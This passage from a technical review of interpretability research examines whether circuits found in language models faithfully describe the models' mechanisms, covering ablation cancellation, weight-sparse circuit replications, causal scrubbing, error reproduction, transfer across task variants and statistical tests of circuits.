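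The human ratings also do not settle how features compare with hidden neurons, because Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the model's activations as a neuron, even if no nonlinear function acts on it. Arora and colleagues examined hidden neurons in a 500-node circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase and found some with a clear role, such as one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are harder to summarize. For example, one is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

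They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. To explain how an instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. A language model, not human raters, wrote those descriptions. In a fairer comparison, people would rate the hidden neurons and SAE features with the largest effects on the same task in the same model, without knowing which were which.

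## Circuits that score well but misdescribe the model

When two circuits score equally, researchers comparing features with neurons treat the smaller one as the better explanation. This makes sense only if a circuit that scores well also works the way the model does. Some researchers doubt that it does, and their objection has three premises.

Faithfulness and completeness both compare outputs. A circuit has a faithfulness of 1 if its average logit difference equals the model's, regardless of what happens in the intermediate layers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit with ten connections may compute a very different function from the model and still match its output on one prompt by coincidence. A larger circuit may be closer to the model overall but further from it on that prompt. Agreement on many varied prompts is better evidence that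 a circuit computes a similar function to the model, but prompts from a single template are not very varied.

The objection also rests on the assumption that many sets of nodes can give the right output. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 nodes out of 1,000, and a set doesn't have to compute much to choose between "is" and "are". Chen, Jin and colleagues found two IOI circuits that share few connections, which shows that very different sets can pass. In computer vision, researchers have even got good performance from networks with random weights just by choosing which parts to mask.

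Only the remaining premise is contentious. It holds that a search for small, high-scoring sets can find sets that work differently from the model. Suppose one set in a million gives the right output by accident. A researcher who tests a single set, chosen for other reasons, will almost never find one of these. A search that compares millions of sets probably will, and it will select the accidental set over the real mechanism if the accidental set is smaller.

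### How ablated nodes cancel out

Ablating a node can raise or lower the logit difference, so the effects of several ablations can cancel out. Suppose four nodes add 5, 4, −2 and −3 to the logit difference on every prompt. The full model then has a logit difference of 4, and the empty circuit has 0. A circuit that contains only the node worth 4 has a faithfulness of 1, because the three ablated nodes add up to zero. Its complement therefore has a logit difference of 0, so the completeness score is perfect too. But the circuit omits the node with the largest effect. Ablating that node alone lowers the logit difference from 4 to −1, and the model gives the wrong answer.

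In a four-node network, the effects of the ablated nodes would cancel only by coincidence, but thousands of nodes can be combined in so many ways that a search can probably find a small circuit for which they cancel almost exactly. Real networks also aren't additive, which gives the search other ways to reach the right output.

### The weight-sparse circuits

The most direct evidence comes from circuits whose nodes are neurons and similarly small units, not SAE features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they gave every node a mask that either keeps the node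 or fixes its activation at its mean. They trained the masks to minimize the task loss, which is lower when the circuit assigns the right answer a higher probability, plus a penalty for circuit size.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits badly damaged the models' performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

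In February 2026, another researcher repeated the work with models trained on short stories. The main result mostly held, since the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary ones on two of three tasks. But the researcher also found several signs that the circuits did not work the way the models did.

One test compared a real pronoun task with a nonsense one. In the real task, the model continues a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. The smaller circuit for the real task is somewhat reassuring, but there is no reason to think the model learned the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled that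 circuit from parts that normally do something else. A normalized faithfulness score would expose this circuit, because the full model does not perform the nonsense task, but it would not expose a circuit assembled in the same way for a task the model does perform.

Some nodes in the circuits for real tasks also changed their role. One attention head attended from the last token to the name in the original model, but attended equally to all tokens in the pruned model because the search had removed every node that controlled its attention. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

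A third test used new prompts. In a simplified version of IOI, a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with the pronoun that matches the first name. The researcher trained the masks only on prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, where a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it cannot be relying mainly on this shortcut. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached a low enough loss to be usable. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, as the shortcut would.

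### The effect of layer normalization

Part of the problem comes from layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the residual stream has a size of 20. After normalization, the signal is 10 / 20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes has a signal of 1 before normalization. If ablating everything else shrinks the residual stream to a size of 2, the normalized signal is still 0.5, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 20.

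The researcher prevented this by freezing the divisor at its value in the original model. The search then needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. The circuits also did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one, so freezing the divisor does not solve the whole problem. The researcher notes that all 100 searches for each model used the same tuned settings, which may by chance have suited one model better than the other.

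Unlike Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, the researcher used zero ablation in these experiments, because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss. The researcher now suspects that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The results are therefore strong evidence against training masks with zero ablation, but weaker evidence against training them with mean ablation.

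### Why feature circuits may suffer less

Marks et al. and Arora et al. use mean ablation and train no masks. They rank nodes by their estimated effects in the intact model, which leaves little opportunity to exploit cancellation. In the four-node example, this ranking would put the node worth 5 first, so it could never select the node worth 4 by itself.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that trained masks give much smaller circuits than attribution at every target loss. They present this as an advantage, but after the replication it is unclear how much of the reduction in size comes from better selection and how much from circuits that work differently from the model.

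The partner prompts in the agreement suite also rule out a shortcut like the one in the pronoun task. A circuit might predict the right verb by reversing the attractor's number, which works whenever the two nouns differ in number. But the attractor is the same in both prompts of a pair, so a feature that responds only to the attractor has an attribution score of zero.

Attribution still leaves room for selection, because researchers choose between attribution methods, often by comparing scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, used ten methods to decide which components to remove from a model. The accuracy the model retained had a correlation of −0.78 with the faithfulness of each method's circuits, so methods that found more faithful circuits tended to choose worse components to remove. A version of integrated gradients had strong faithfulness but preserved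 only 57.1% of the original accuracy, hardly more than random removal. Shrinking a model is a different goal from explaining a task, and ten methods are a small sample, but the result shows that a high faithfulness score does not guarantee a good ranking of components.

None of these experiments tested SAE features. The closest evidence on features concerns whether the same nodes matter from one prompt to the next. Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using the 10% of nodes with the highest attribution. They then measured the share of each circuit's nodes that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With integrated gradients, the median share was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Features in Gemma-2-2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons. A single feature circuit for a task may therefore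 leave out most of the features with large effects on any given prompt, although some variation is expected because features respond to a prompt's content.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is not a perfect test and compare it with a stricter one from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Causal scrubbing requires a hypothesis about what each node in the circuit represents, not just a list of nodes. It then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference.

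For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and must say whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the two results, and node C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is greater than 3 in both, so the hypothesis permits swapping A's activations between them. It doesn't permit swapping B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works back from the output to the input and makes all the permitted swaps at once, using randomly chosen inputs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same.

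For subject-verb agreement, the test would replace a plural-subject feature's activation with its activation on another prompt with a plural subject. Faithfulness, unlike this test, doesn't require a claim about what a feature means, so a circuit can pass even if its features have been described wrongly or not at all.

Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers. One classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypotheses about it preserved between 72% and 88% of its performance, and the most detailed hypothesis preserved the least. The other transformer predicts repeated text using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The standard account of these heads preserved only 35% of performance, which rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along additional paths.

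Under causal scrubbing, therefore, activations that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable, and setting any node outside the circuit to any value it normally takes must not disrupt the task. The weight-sparse circuits met the first requirement on some tasks but not on others. The second requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation's, which tests only one value per node.

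Gao, Rajaram and colleagues still argue that mean ablation does little to undermine their results. If it pushes the model into an abnormal state, this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so a circuit's score is more likely to be too low than too high. They also check that ablating the circuit destroys performance, which makes it less likely that the mean-ablated nodes were essential. The first argument is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but weaker for one found by a search, because the search selects for the rare cases in which an abnormal state helps. The completeness check does not rule out cancellation, since the single node worth 4 also had a perfect completeness score.

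Redwood Research warn that an incomplete hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing, for example one that ignores nodes that only lower performance on the prompts tested, such as the negative name movers. The method also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset. A score of 86% is hard to interpret, and one of the developers later admitted being confused about what such numbers mean. They suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

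### Mistakes that circuits do not reproduce

A circuit that works like the model should also make the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by splitting prompts into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, then measuring how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. GPT-2 small made 884 mistakes on 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows results for four circuits of attention heads or connections under mean ablation.

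| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, chosen by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-chosen circuit has nearly perfect faithfulness but corrects about 85% of the model's mistakes. This barely lowers faithfulness because the model is wrong on less than 1% of the prompts. Circuits can also fail to reproduce a model's mistakes when those mistakes are common. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38.4% of the prompts used to choose the circuit. With 1% of the connections, the circuit matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

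Another possible explanation is that mistakes are close calls, which any disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on science questions shrank, and one reversed. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 matched 46.7% of the narrowly right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones. On IOI, however, the gap remained for every circuit in the table.

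Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the hand-chosen circuit. On new prompts, restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes, and biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

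Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced the object word with "snack" in the input to these heads, changing "gave a bone to" to "gave a snack to". The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced the model's mistakes. The object is irrelevant to the task but affects the model's answer, and the published circuit omits this influence. That circuit describes reasonably well how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, but it is a poor account of when the model fails.

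A circuit could make the same mistakes as the model for different reasons, and Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction necessary but not sufficient. The problem also doesn't appear on every task. On a task that involves completing a Python function's documentation, one circuit matched 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its right answers. It would be easy to measure the same thing for SAE feature circuits on agreement prompts with an attractor, if the model makes enough mistakes.

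### Other versions of the same task

A circuit may also fail on prompts that ask for the same thing in a different form. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit of connections for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing on a related variant only if its faithfulness dropped by more than the sampling noise.

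| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, a model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what a given box contains. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

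A failed transfer shows that a circuit found with one template is not necessarily the circuit for the task. The circuit may still describe the model accurately on the prompts used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao interpret the results as the model handling the two variants differently, which may be correct.

A circuit that scores well on a mixed dataset can look like one mechanism when it actually combines two. Rai, Geva and Yao searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. But the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two circuits, with only 2% of its connections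 in neither.

### Ablating random or adversarial subsets

Cancellation is possible because the test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. Researchers in parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple parts, ran into the same problem and address it by ablating only some of the outside nodes at a time, chosen either at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging subset. If these nodes are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them the researcher ablates.

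In the four-node example, suppose the researcher keeps the node worth 4 and ablates each of the others with probability one half. The eight equally likely logit differences are 4, 9, 2, 1, 7, 6, −1 and 4. Their average equals the model's value of 4, so a faithfulness score computed from it would still be perfect. To detect the mismatch, the researcher has to measure how far each result is from the model's value. This distance is 2.5 on average and 5 at most.

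This extends the subset criterion of Wang and colleagues to nodes outside the circuit, and again there are too many subsets to test. An adversarial search is more likely than random sampling to find a subset that makes the circuit fail, but it can also break a good circuit by combining thousands of tiny effects that happen to push the output in the same direction. The parameter-decomposition researchers reduce this risk by requiring the search to use one subset for a whole batch of prompts. Some such restriction seems essential for SAE circuits, which can leave out tens of thousands of features.

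### Comparisons with random circuits

An easier check is to compare the circuit with random ones of the same size, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did for their copying circuits. In *CircuitKIT*'s test of refusal, the chosen circuit recovered 85% of the effect, while a random one of the same size recovered almost none.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal statistical tests. They also proposed three stricter tests of what an ideal circuit would do:

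- Equivalence: the circuit and the model each do better than the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. All six circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks.

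| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit failed all three, and removing about 20% of its connections made little difference to its faithfulness. But it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

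The equivalence test is less strict than it looks. The earlier circuit, with logit differences of 8 and 0 where the model has 4 both times, would pass because the circuit and the model each do better once. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant deviation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a deviation.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits also does little to control for selection. A search that has compared thousands of candidates should beat 100 random ones even if its result is meaningless, and the 30-node circuit for the nonsense task would almost certainly have done so. A better control repeats the whole search where there is nothing to find, as the nonsense task did. For SAE features, the search could be repeated on the random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues. Faithfulness and completeness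 scores also need testing, and could be given checks similar to those in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which examines whether SAE benchmark scores are stable when the SAE is retrained, agree with a known ground truth, and distinguish different stages of training.

### New prompts and predictions

Held-out prompts of the same type reveal overfitting to particular words, but only new types of prompt reveal a shortcut. In the replication, only same-gender prompts separated the good circuits from the bad. Li and colleagues report a more encouraging result for attention heads. They chose eight heads using only sequences of symbols, then ablated them on prompts that required weighing written reports, such as "the item is open". Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. This is evidence that the heads matter beyond the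 original prompts, but not that they are sufficient.

A researcher can also record each kept feature's activation in the intact model and again with everything else ablated, then compare the two. If a feature that normally marks plural subjects responds to something else after the ablation, the circuit no longer works as described, even if it scores well. This comparison needs no new method, and it would have revealed the node that became a question detector only after pruning.

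A more demanding test is to use the circuit to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error, as the circuit also predicted. A circuit that produced the right outputs by accident would be unlikely to predict such specific failures.

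The closest equivalent for SAE features is Marks and colleagues' profession classifier. It became more accurate on gender-balanced biographies after they removed the features they judged irrelevant. This improvement is evidence that their descriptions of those features were largely right, evidence that faithfulness and completeness scores could not have provided.
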